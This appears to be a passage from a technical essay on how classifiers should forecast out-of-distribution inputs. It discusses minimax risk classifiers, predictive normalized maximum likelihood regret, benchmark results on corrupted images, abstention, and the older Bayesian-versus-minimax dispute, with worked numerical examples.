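Real versions use many averages, often computed from a network's last layer. Each additional average shrinks the set, but the margins have to widen to hold for all the averages at once. With 1,000 averages of quantities between 0 and 1, the margin in this example would grow from 4.3 to 7.3 points.

The limit on the error holds only if the true distribution is in the set. Mazuelas and colleagues choose the margins so that it is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the training examples are independent draws from the distribution on which people will use the classifier. OOD inputs break this condition. If 5 per cent of the post office's mail were foreign and the clerk measured the rule's accuracy on domestic mail alone, the error over all mail could be as high as $0.95 \times 0.123 + 0.05 = 0.167$. Widening the margins to allow for foreign mail would require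 knowing its share of the mail.

Recent work mostly concerns computation. The original training problem has $2^K - 1$ constraints for every training example, or 61 million for 60,000 images and ten labels. In *Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and Pérez (2025) start with a small set of constraints and repeatedly add those that the current solution violates most. This made training up to ten times faster in general and about a hundred times faster with many labels. The method keeps the same guarantee under the same condition.

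Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, adapted the approach to deep networks. They use a family of losses,

$$\ell_\beta(p, y) = \beta\big(1 - p_y^{1/\beta}\big),$$

which equals $1 - p_y$ for $\beta = 1$ and approaches the log score as $\beta$ grows. For every $\beta$ in between, the loss is at least $1 - p_y$, the chance of error if the classifier picks a label at random according to its own probabilities. The worst-case loss is therefore also an upper limit on that error, again if the truth is in the set. In their tests, networks trained this way were accurate and better calibrated than earlier networks with similar losses, especially when some training labels were wrong.

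The probabilities from these networks generally differ, however, from nature's worst-case probabilities, which Bondugula and colleagues prove are proportional to $p_y^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. For $\beta = 2$, a forecast of 0.9 corresponds to a worst case of 0.75. A forecaster who knew that the true probability was 0.75 would minimize this loss by reporting 0.9, so the loss is not proper. The forecast and nature's choice coincide only in the limit of the log score.

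### Regret against a class of models

Another approach lets nature choose any label but measures the forecaster's performance by regret instead of excess loss. Regret compares the forecaster's loss with that of the best model in a fixed class, where the best model is chosen after the label is known.

Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the comparison as a contest with a genie. The genie knows the label of the new input but has to use a model from the class, and that model has to fit the training data as well. For each candidate label $y$, add the new input with that label to the training set and refit the model. Let $a_y$ be the probability that the refitted model gives to $y$. If $y$ is the true label, the regret of a forecast $p$ under the log score is

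$$-\ln p_y - (-\ln a_y) = \ln \frac{a_y}{p_y}.$$

Fogel and Feder showed in 2018 that the forecast with the lowest worst-case regret is

$$p_y = \frac{a_y}{A}, \qquad A = \sum_{k=1}^K a_k.$$

The forecast's regret is $\ln A$ whichever label is true. Any other forecast gives some label a lower probability, so its regret is higher if that label is true. The method is called predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML). It extends an older method for sequences of data that *Deep pNML* (2019) credits to Shtarkov (1987).

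If the class can fit either of two labels with a probability near 1, the forecast gives each label one half and the regret is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If the fitted probabilities are 0.99 and 0.05, the forecast for the first label is $0.99/1.04 = 0.952$ and the regret is $\ln 1.04 = 0.039$. Adding a label to the training set never lowers the probability the fitted model gives that label, so the sum of the fitted probabilities, $A$, is at least 1. With $K$ labels, the regret therefore lies between 0 and $\ln K$.

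The forecast can also be uniform over only some of the labels. Suppose that, for the post office's unfamiliar mark, the highest probability any model in a class assigns is 0.95 for 1, 0.95 for 7, and 0.01 for each other digit. Then $A = 1.98$, and the forecast gives 1 and 7 a probability of 0.480 each and the other eight digits about 0.005 each. The uniform prediction would put 80 per cent of its probability on those eight digits.

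A low regret does not guarantee a low loss. If the mark does mean 4, this forecast has a log score of 5.29, compared with 2.30 for the uniform prediction. The regret is only 0.683 because the genie's model also does badly, giving the digit 4 a probability of 0.01. The guarantee is useful only to the extent that some model in the class gives the true label a high probability.

### What "far" means for a model class

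*Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) gives the example of a classifier that has seen only sedans and large buses. A limousine is as long as a bus but as low as a sedan. One model that fits the training data might label it a bus because of its length, and another might label it a sedan because of its height, so the forecast should be uncertain.

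Whether an input counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on what the models can fit, not directly on its distance from the data. Suppose the inputs are numbers, with many training examples of label 0 between 0 and 2 and many of label 1 between 5 and 8. For every number, each model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one of the labels. The table shows the pNML forecast for label 1 with three classes of model.

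| New input | Label 1 above a single threshold | Label 1 inside a single interval | Label 1 inside any number of intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, between the two groups | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6.5, between two examples of label 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 100, far outside the data | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model with a single threshold cannot give the input 100 label 0 without misclassifying every training example of label 1. The forecast is therefore confident there, even though the nearest example is 92 units away. A model with one interval can fit the training examples and give 100 either label, because the interval may end anywhere beyond the last example. If models can use any number of intervals, they can fit the training examples and give any new input either label, so the forecast is always one half.

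Deep networks resemble the last column, because they can fit almost any label. Even linear classifiers in two dimensions gave the uniform prediction over most of the plane in Zhou's example. If a straight line can separate the two classes whichever label the new point gets, larger weights can push both refitted probabilities towards 1. Zhou penalizes large weights during refitting, which excludes far-fetched explanations. The strength of the penalty determines how quickly confidence falls with distance from the data, much as the rate of change does in the smoothness example.

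Refitting a network for every label of every new input would also take far too long. Zhou and Levine summarize the training data in a Gaussian distribution over the weights, so each refit needs only a few steps. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. Their method was underconfident on clean images but better calibrated than ordinary networks and Bayesian averages as the corruption worsened.

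### Regret as an OOD score

Bibas and colleagues avoid refitting by keeping the network's features fixed and updating only the output layer, for which they derive a formula. If the trained network gives label $k$ a probability $p_k$, the updated probability is

$$a_k = \frac{p_k}{p_k + p_k^{\,s}\,(1-p_k)}.$$

The number $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how poorly the training data cover the direction of the new input's features. At $s = 0$, the update changes nothing and the regret is zero. The table gives the regret for two labels.

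| $s$ | Network's top probability 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.079 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.401 | 0.405 |

Bibas and colleagues say that the regret is zero when the network is certain of a label, wherever the input lies. They show this on measurements of iris flowers, where the regret is low in two corners of the plot that contain no data but are far from the decision boundary. The formula supports this for any fixed $s$ below 1. But at $s = 1$, it gives a regret of 0.405 for two labels, because the update can then raise the probability of even a very unlikely label to about one half.

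The regret therefore does not measure distance, but it works well as a score for detecting OOD inputs. In one experiment, Bibas and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. Using the regret as the score instead of the network's highest probability raised the AUC from 82.6 to 96.2 per cent. The method needed no OOD images or retraining. The benchmark *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes the regret among its detection scores.

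The AUC does not measure the quality of the pNML forecasts, which can in principle be close to uniform. When a network is almost certain of one of 100 labels, the formula at $s = 1$ gives that label a probability of 0.020 and each of the others 0.0099.

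## What the worst-case assumption costs

The uniform prediction ignores what the network has learned, so it wastes a good answer whenever the network would have been right. How often the network must be right to do better depends on its confidence. Suppose it gives one label a fixed probability and splits the rest equally among the others. Let $s_{\text{right}}$ be its log score when the favoured label is true and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ its log score otherwise. Its expected score beats the uniform prediction's $\ln K$ if its accuracy is above

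$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - \ln K}{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}.$$

With ten labels, a network that gives its top label a probability of 0.55 and splits the rest evenly must be right 29 per cent of the time to match the expected log loss of a uniform forecast. The required accuracy rises to 51 per cent at a probability of 0.91 and 75 per cent at 0.999. Whether the uniform forecast has the lower loss in practice therefore depends partly on the unfamiliar inputs that networks actually receive.

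### Scores on corrupted images

Networks usually do better than the uniform prediction on photographs degraded by noise, blur or bad weather. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. Across eight methods, accuracy ranged from 70.0 to 77.9 per cent and the log score, where lower is better, from 0.815 to 1.380. The uniform prediction gets 10 per cent and 2.303. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, an ordinary network got 50.5 per cent and 2.756, compared with 1 per cent and 4.605 for the uniform prediction.

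*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for small Transformers, averaged over 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The table shows the results for SNGP. The last column gives the log score of a cruder forecaster that predicts the same label as SNGP, always assigns it a probability equal to SNGP's average accuracy at that severity, and splits the remaining probability equally among the other labels.

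| Severity | Accuracy | SNGP's log score | Cruder forecaster's log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 72.7% | 0.807 | 1.186 |
| 1 | 69.3% | 0.921 | 1.291 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 1.234 | 1.518 |
| 5 | 50.8% | 1.747 | 1.774 |

Even at the highest severity, SNGP scores well below 2.303. But by then it is so overconfident that its probabilities for individual images are hardly better than using one fixed confidence level for every image. An ordinary output layer scores 1.718 at that severity, slightly better than SNGP.

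Larger pretrained networks can be more accurate, but their accuracy also falls as the corruption increases. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), a pretrained vision Transformer was about 86 per cent accurate on mildly corrupted CIFAR-100 images and about 60 per cent accurate on the most severely corrupted ones.

These results don't contradict the minimax theorem, which concerns the worst case and not the average. The benchmark also excludes the worst case, because each corruption leaves the true label unchanged. A blurred frog is still a frog, whereas the minimax argument allows its true label to become "ship". The scores do show that a system that gave the uniform prediction on every corrupted image would perform much worse in these tests, while guarding against label changes that never happen in them.

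### Whether a blurred frog is familiar

Another reply is that corrupted images are not out-of-distribution (OOD), though researchers disagree about this. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) reports that an early evaluation treated all such images as OOD, while later ones treated them as in-distribution. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) object that calling them OOD contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalizing beyond the training data. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) accordingly counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still the right label.

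Under this reply, the bad scores no longer count against the uniform prediction, but the theory behind that prediction is weaker. Liu and colleagues define the in-distribution region by where the training data come from, and their proof takes the learned prediction there as given. If the region also includes blurred images, the training data no longer determine the label probabilities throughout it. Someone then has to assume that blurring preserves labels, which is the kind of assumption the minimax formulation was supposed to avoid.

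*ImageNet-OOD* describes a third convention, failure detection, which counts a corrupted image as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. This is closer to what a user wants, since a detector is then not penalized for rejecting images the classifier would get wrong. But the boundary then depends on the classifier as well as the data, and locating it requires the true labels.

Existing detectors do not follow the broader definition either. All the detectors examined in *ImageNet-OOD* react to image corruption as well as to new kinds of object. A system that applied the minimax rule with such a detector would flatten its predictions on many images it could have classified.

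Training a network to give the uniform prediction has a similar drawback. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with outlier exposure, using the uniform distribution as the target on a set of unrelated images. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new kinds of object, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on images with altered appearance and unchanged labels, and also reduced accuracy on familiar images.

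The loss of accuracy can be avoided. In the 2020 tests, SNGP, which uses no outliers in training, classified 74.6 per cent of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 72.9 per cent for an ordinary network. Its average log score was 0.935 against 1.059, where lower is better. SNGP scored this well because it did not follow the minimax rule on these images, which would have meant a uniform prediction and a score of 2.303.

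### Distance is not the same as ignorance

An input can lie far from the training data and still have an answer that those data determine. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, demonstrate this with a synthetic regression task. The target is the function

$$f(x,y) = \sin(x^2 + y^2),$$

and the 1,200 training points lie in a quarter-ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. The test points, or queries, lie between 2.2 and 4 units from it.

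The function depends only on $u = x^2 + y^2$ and repeats whenever $u$ grows by $2\pi$. The training data cover values of $u$ from 1 to 4.84. At a distance of 3 from the origin, $u$ is 9. Subtracting $2\pi$ gives 2.72, which is inside that range, so the function has the same value there as at a training distance of about 1.65. At a distance of 2.5, $u$ is 6.25, and no shift by a multiple of $2\pi$ brings it into the range. Periodicity and the training data therefore determine the function's value at 3 but not at 2.5, even though 2.5 is closer to the training data.

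Rocha and colleagues ran a program that searches through formulas made from a fixed set of operations. It recovered the function from the training data, and periodicity then determined the answers to 56.3 per cent of the distant queries, with errors of about $10^{-16}$. The full formula also gives values for the rest, but Rocha and colleagues do not count these as determined. The determined queries were on average farther from the nearest training point than the others (1.16 units against 0.82), and an ensemble of six networks disagreed more about them (0.78 against 0.57). Distance and disagreement therefore separated the two groups in the wrong direction, with AUCs of 0.69 and 0.67, and a detector with a distance threshold would tend to reject the answerable queries first.

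The direction in which an input departs from the training data can also matter more than how far it departs. In another test, the target depended only on the distance from the origin, and the networks received that distance as their input. The networks' error was 0.049 on familiar inputs and 0.046 at unfamiliar angles, but 4.88 at unfamiliar distances.

These examples count against using distance as a proxy for the domain probability, but they do not refute the minimax argument. The training data cover only 0.61 of a period, and many functions match the sine on the quarter-ring but differ from it elsewhere. An unrestricted nature could choose any of them. Treating a query as determined means trusting the recovered formula beyond the data, much as the threshold classifier in the previous section assigned high confidence to a number 92 units from its nearest example.

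How much such trust is justified depends on how the formula was found. The search found the correct formula when the data had no noise and sine was a permitted operation. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula without warning. That formula still scored clearly better than its rivals on the team's criterion, and only its poor fit to the training data showed that it was wrong. For most image classification tasks, nobody has a candidate formula to check this way.

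### Pickup trucks and dogs

Some OOD inputs resemble a known class closely enough for its label to be useful. For example, CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, and a CIFAR-10 classifier has a label for trucks. In a footnote to the 2022 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues call the uniform strategy conservative and say it assumes an adversarial OOD distribution, which puts its probability on the class most different from the prediction. They give the pickup truck as an example of data that are not completely adversarial, where "a non-uniform distribution is still sensible in the practical context", but they leave such cases outside the scope of the minimax analysis.

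Suppose nine out of ten people would label a picture of a pickup truck "truck" and the tenth would choose "automobile". A forecast of 0.55 for "truck" and 0.05 for each other label has an expected log score of $0.9 \times 0.598 + 0.1 \times 2.996 = 0.838$, against 2.303 for the uniform prediction. Even someone who knew only that the picture showed a road vehicle could guarantee a score of 0.693 by splitting the probability equally between those two labels.

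A classifier cannot distinguish a helpful resemblance from a misleading one. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance between features had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network matches a pickup to "truck" in the same way, although that label is reasonable and "cat" is wrong for a dog. Someone has to supply the knowledge of which substitutions are harmless.

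Benchmarks can also count correct recognition as overconfidence. When CIFAR-100 serves as the OOD set for a CIFAR-10 classifier, confidently labeling a pickup "truck" counts as a detection failure. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the OOD set included a class from the training data. Correcting the test procedure raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. Part of the seemingly dangerous overconfidence came from the classifier recognizing a class it had learned.

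### When none of the labels is right

When a digit classifier is shown a picture of a frog, the uniform prediction gives each digit a probability of 0.1. These probabilities sum to 1, so the prediction is not neutral about whether the picture shows a digit. If "none of these" were an eleventh label, it would be the correct one, and the prediction would receive an infinite log score for giving it zero probability.

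Adding that label and repeating the minimax argument helps only slightly. If nature can choose any of the eleven labels, the best forecast gives each a probability of 1/11, which still leaves a probability of 10/11 that the frog is a digit. The forecaster can improve on this only by ruling out some of nature's choices.

The natural assumption is that OOD inputs never have one of the original labels. The forecast is then $w f_k$ for each digit $k$ and $1-w$ for "none of these", where $w$ is the domain probability and $f$ is the learned prediction. If $w$ and $f$ are correct, these are the true probabilities, so no worst-case assumption is needed. The difficulty is then entirely in finding $w$.

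The extra label also increases the loss caused by errors in $w$. Suppose a detector gives an oddly written 7 a domain probability of 0.05, and the learned prediction for 7 is 0.91. With the extra label, the forecast for 7 is $0.05 \times 0.91 = 0.0455$, and the log score is 3.09. Under the original mixture formula, the forecast is 0.1405 and the log score is 1.96, because the uniform part still gives 7 some probability.

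A network also needs examples to learn the extra label from. Li and colleagues trained one to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the familiar classes. They conclude that an "anything else" class works only if its training examples are representative of later inputs. They consider this unrealistic for a self-driving car, which may encounter something different each time.

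Tests can hide this failure if they draw the training and test outliers from the same dataset. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) points out that a detector may learn to recognize one OOD dataset and still transfer perfectly between two halves of it. The paper proposes testing on entire datasets withheld from fitting.

A classifier that abstains doesn't have to describe the unfamiliar input. Suppose a wrong label incurs a loss of 1, a right one incurs none, and abstaining incurs a loss of $c$. With ten labels, guessing uniformly at random has an expected loss of 0.9 whatever the true label is, and no other way of choosing a label guarantees less. Abstaining is therefore the minimax choice if $c$ is below 0.9. A clerk who takes the uniform prediction at face value will reach the same decision, because every label then has an expected loss of 0.9. So the uniform prediction can be a false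 description of the frog and still lead to the right action. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that abstention can come with guarantees if the learner sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs.

Under the worst-case assumption, the system also abstains on inputs it would have classified correctly. Rocha and colleagues note that a forced-choice benchmark scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. In their view, abstaining has value only in real use, and only where the surrounding system treats "unknown" as an outcome.

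### The charge that detectors answer the wrong questions

Flat probabilities can mean that an input is unfamiliar or that a familiar input is ambiguous. A clerk might ask a colleague to read an ambiguous digit but send back a photograph of a frog. Li and colleagues extend this point into a general objection. They argue that users want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but methods that use the predicted probabilities measure whether the network is unsure which familiar label to assign. Methods that use the features measure whether those features are unusual.

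A network's uncertainty about an image often doesn't match whether the image comes from outside the training distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one reasonable label. Networks are uncertain about these images even though they are in-distribution, and uncertainty scores separated them from truly new kinds of object with an AUC of only about 0.6. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images can also go undetected. When Li and colleagues set thresholds for 14 ImageNet networks to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, more than 60 per cent of OOD images also passed on average.

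They found even higher rates in a language task, where a network judged whether one sentence follows from another. More than 92 per cent of examples from each of two other datasets passed as familiar. One of them, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training set, so accepting its examples isn't clearly a mistake, as with the blurred frog.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images to find out how much of the problem lies in the features. Ordinary detectors never get such training. Even with the largest network they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, this "oracle" had an error of more than 5 per cent on images of new kinds of object. A nonlinear classifier or another layer of the network might separate the images better, so calling this error irreducible, as they do, is too strong as a claim about the images. The larger gap between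 ordinary detectors and the oracle is harder to dismiss. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap on other benchmarks, though it traces some earlier failures to a faulty test.

The argument also covers Bayesian averaging. As familiar data accumulate, the range of plausible weights narrows, and the uncertainty from that range shrinks everywhere. Li and colleagues showed this with a Laplace approximation for an ordinary linear output layer. With more training data, its detection performance fell towards that of a single network. SNGP also uses a Laplace approximation for its output layer, and its finite set of random features exposes it to the same effect. An exact Gaussian process avoids this effect.

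This criticism applies only partly to the minimax formulation, which specifies the probabilities a classifier should report and does not require anyone to recover the domain probability from them. A uniform prediction on a frog meets that standard even if an ambiguous digit gets equally flat probabilities. But the optimal rule needs the domain probability as an input, and a network that estimates it from label uncertainty or distances between features is subject to the errors that Li and colleagues describe. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, which Liu and colleagues also want.

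### The older dispute over minimax

Statisticians argued about worst-case reasoning long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Minimax Analysis*, a chapter of a decision theory textbook, Berger (1985) says that the minimax approach is inconsistent with standard sets of axioms for rational choice. He begins the chapter by asking when the method can be useful, and says that many Bayesians would deny that the chapter is of any interest.

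An example with ten labels illustrates the critics' concern. A forecast of 0.19 for one label and 0.09 for each of the others has a log loss of 1.661 if the favoured label is true and 2.408 if it isn't. The minimax criterion selects the uniform forecast instead, because its loss is always 2.303, which is below 2.408. This choice misses a possible reduction of 0.642 in order to avoid a possible increase of 0.105. Anyone who thought the favoured label had a probability above 0.141 would expect a lower loss from the non-uniform forecast.

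Bayarri and Berger (2003), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, make a similar complaint about planning experiments. Suppose the expected loss of an estimate is $\theta/n$, where $n$ is the sample size and $\theta$ is unknown, and the researcher wants a loss of at most 0.1. If their best guess for $\theta$ is 2, they need a sample of 20. If they use their upper bound of 20, they need 200, and if they use their average over plausible values, 4, they need 40. Bayarri and Berger recommend the average, calling reliance on the best guess "needlessly dogmatic" and reliance on the upper bound "needlessly conservative".

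With 50 observations, one 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion contains the true value only 88.4 per cent of the time in the worst case, which occurs when the true proportion is 0.049 or 0.951. Over a realistic range of problems, the interval is right about 95 per cent of the time, and its defenders think a practical statistician should be happy with it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score over the unfamiliar inputs it will meet matters more than its score under the least favourable labelling.

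Defenders can answer that the averages in these examples rest on knowledge that may be unavailable for OOD inputs. A researcher usually has some idea of which proportions are plausible, but the post office may have no idea what an unfamiliar mark means and cannot learn it from its training data. The worst case is also realistic when someone is trying to cause errors. An attacker cannot change what an input means, but can search for inputs on which the network is confident and wrong, which has much the same effect as an adversarial nature. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, observes that worst-case reasoning remains dominant in fields such as robust optimization despite its obvious limitations and continuing criticism.

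### Learning after the forecast

A Bayesian with no reason to favour any label would also give each a probability of $1/K$. The two approaches give different forecasts when more information arrives. Suppose the post office learns the meanings of nine different unfamiliar marks, each of which could have been a 1 or a 7, and all nine turn out to mean 1. The minimax forecast that a tenth such mark means 1 is still one half, because nature's choice at one input does not restrict its choice at another. A Bayesian who assumes that some fixed share of such marks means 1, and initially considers every share equally likely, would forecast $10/11$, or about 0.91.

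Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy is known to conflict with Bayesian updating, and Grünwald and Dawid warn that their generalized version has the same difficulty. They add, citing Berger, that minimax approaches have problems of their own, but that these dangers do not undermine the mathematics.

New information can make a minimax forecaster worse off. Suppose a clerk knows that 90 per cent of certain marks mean 1 and the rest mean 7. The ink is blue or black, but the clerk doesn't know how common each colour is or how colour relates to meaning. Before the clerk sees the ink, the minimax plan is to give 1 a probability of 0.9 whatever the colour, for an expected log score of 0.325. If the clerk then sees blue ink and updates every distribution in the ambiguity set, the probability that the mark means 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so the minimax forecast becomes 0.5 and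 the score worsens to 0.693. The same happens with black ink, so the clerk abandons the original plan whichever colour turns up.

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) explain such reversals as the result of playing two different games. The games differ in what the agent's opponent, whom they call a bookie, knows when choosing a distribution. The clerk's first plan is best if the bookie has to choose before seeing the ink, and the revised forecast is best if the bookie can choose afterwards. They work out when the minimax choice is to update on the information and when it is to ignore it.

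Liu and colleagues' ambiguity set avoids the inconsistency because it doesn't restrict OOD labels. Nature gains nothing by waiting to see the input, so the two games have the same solution. The inconsistency returns once the forecaster adds knowledge that links different inputs, such as an overall frequency of 1s. More realistic ambiguity sets lead to less cautious forecasts, but they can make those forecasts depend on the order in which nature and the forecaster learn things.

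Minimax rules can also allow poor choices once events turn out better than the worst case. Suppose a player receives either 1 or nothing by luck and can then choose to gain another 1. The best guaranteed total is 1. A player who takes the second payment only after bad luck also never gets less than 1, so the criterion does not rule out that foolish plan. *Subagent perfect minimax*, a forum post, proposes a refinement to address this problem. *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) uses examples to cast doubt on minimax play in games with several moves. The problem does not arise for a single input under the log or Brier score, because only one forecast is minimax.

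### A prior with a limit on the worst case

A forecaster can use a prior over nature's choices and still limit the losses if that prior is wrong. Bayarri and Berger describe this approach as restricted-risk Bayes, which uses one prior but considers only procedures whose risk stays within some constraint.

Suppose we estimate from experience with corrupted images that the network's favoured label is right 70 per cent of the time, and that the other nine labels are equally likely when it is wrong. The forecaster minimizes the expected log score under this prior while keeping the score for every label at or below $B$, which means giving each label a probability of at least $e^{-B}$.

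| Limit on the worst-case log score | Favoured label | Each other label | Expected log score under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (worst case is 3.401) | 0.700 | 0.033 | 1.270 |
| 3.0 | 0.552 | 0.050 | 1.316 |
| 2.5 | 0.261 | 0.082 | 1.690 |
| 2.303 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.303 |

Lowering the worst case from 3.401 to 3.0 raises the expected score by only 0.046. The last step to the full minimax guarantee, from 2.5 to 2.303, raises it by 0.613, by far the largest penalty of any step.

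The mixture formula also limits the worst case, whatever the network predicts. With weight $1-w$ on the uniform part, every label gets a probability of at least $(1-w)/K$, so the log score cannot exceed $\ln K - \ln(1-w)$. With ten labels and equal weights, the limit is 2.996. The limit holds without a prior, but whether it justifies the increase in expected score depends on the prior. At 70 per cent accuracy that increase is small, and if the favoured label were right no more often than any other, the uniform prediction would be the best forecast for the Bayesian too.
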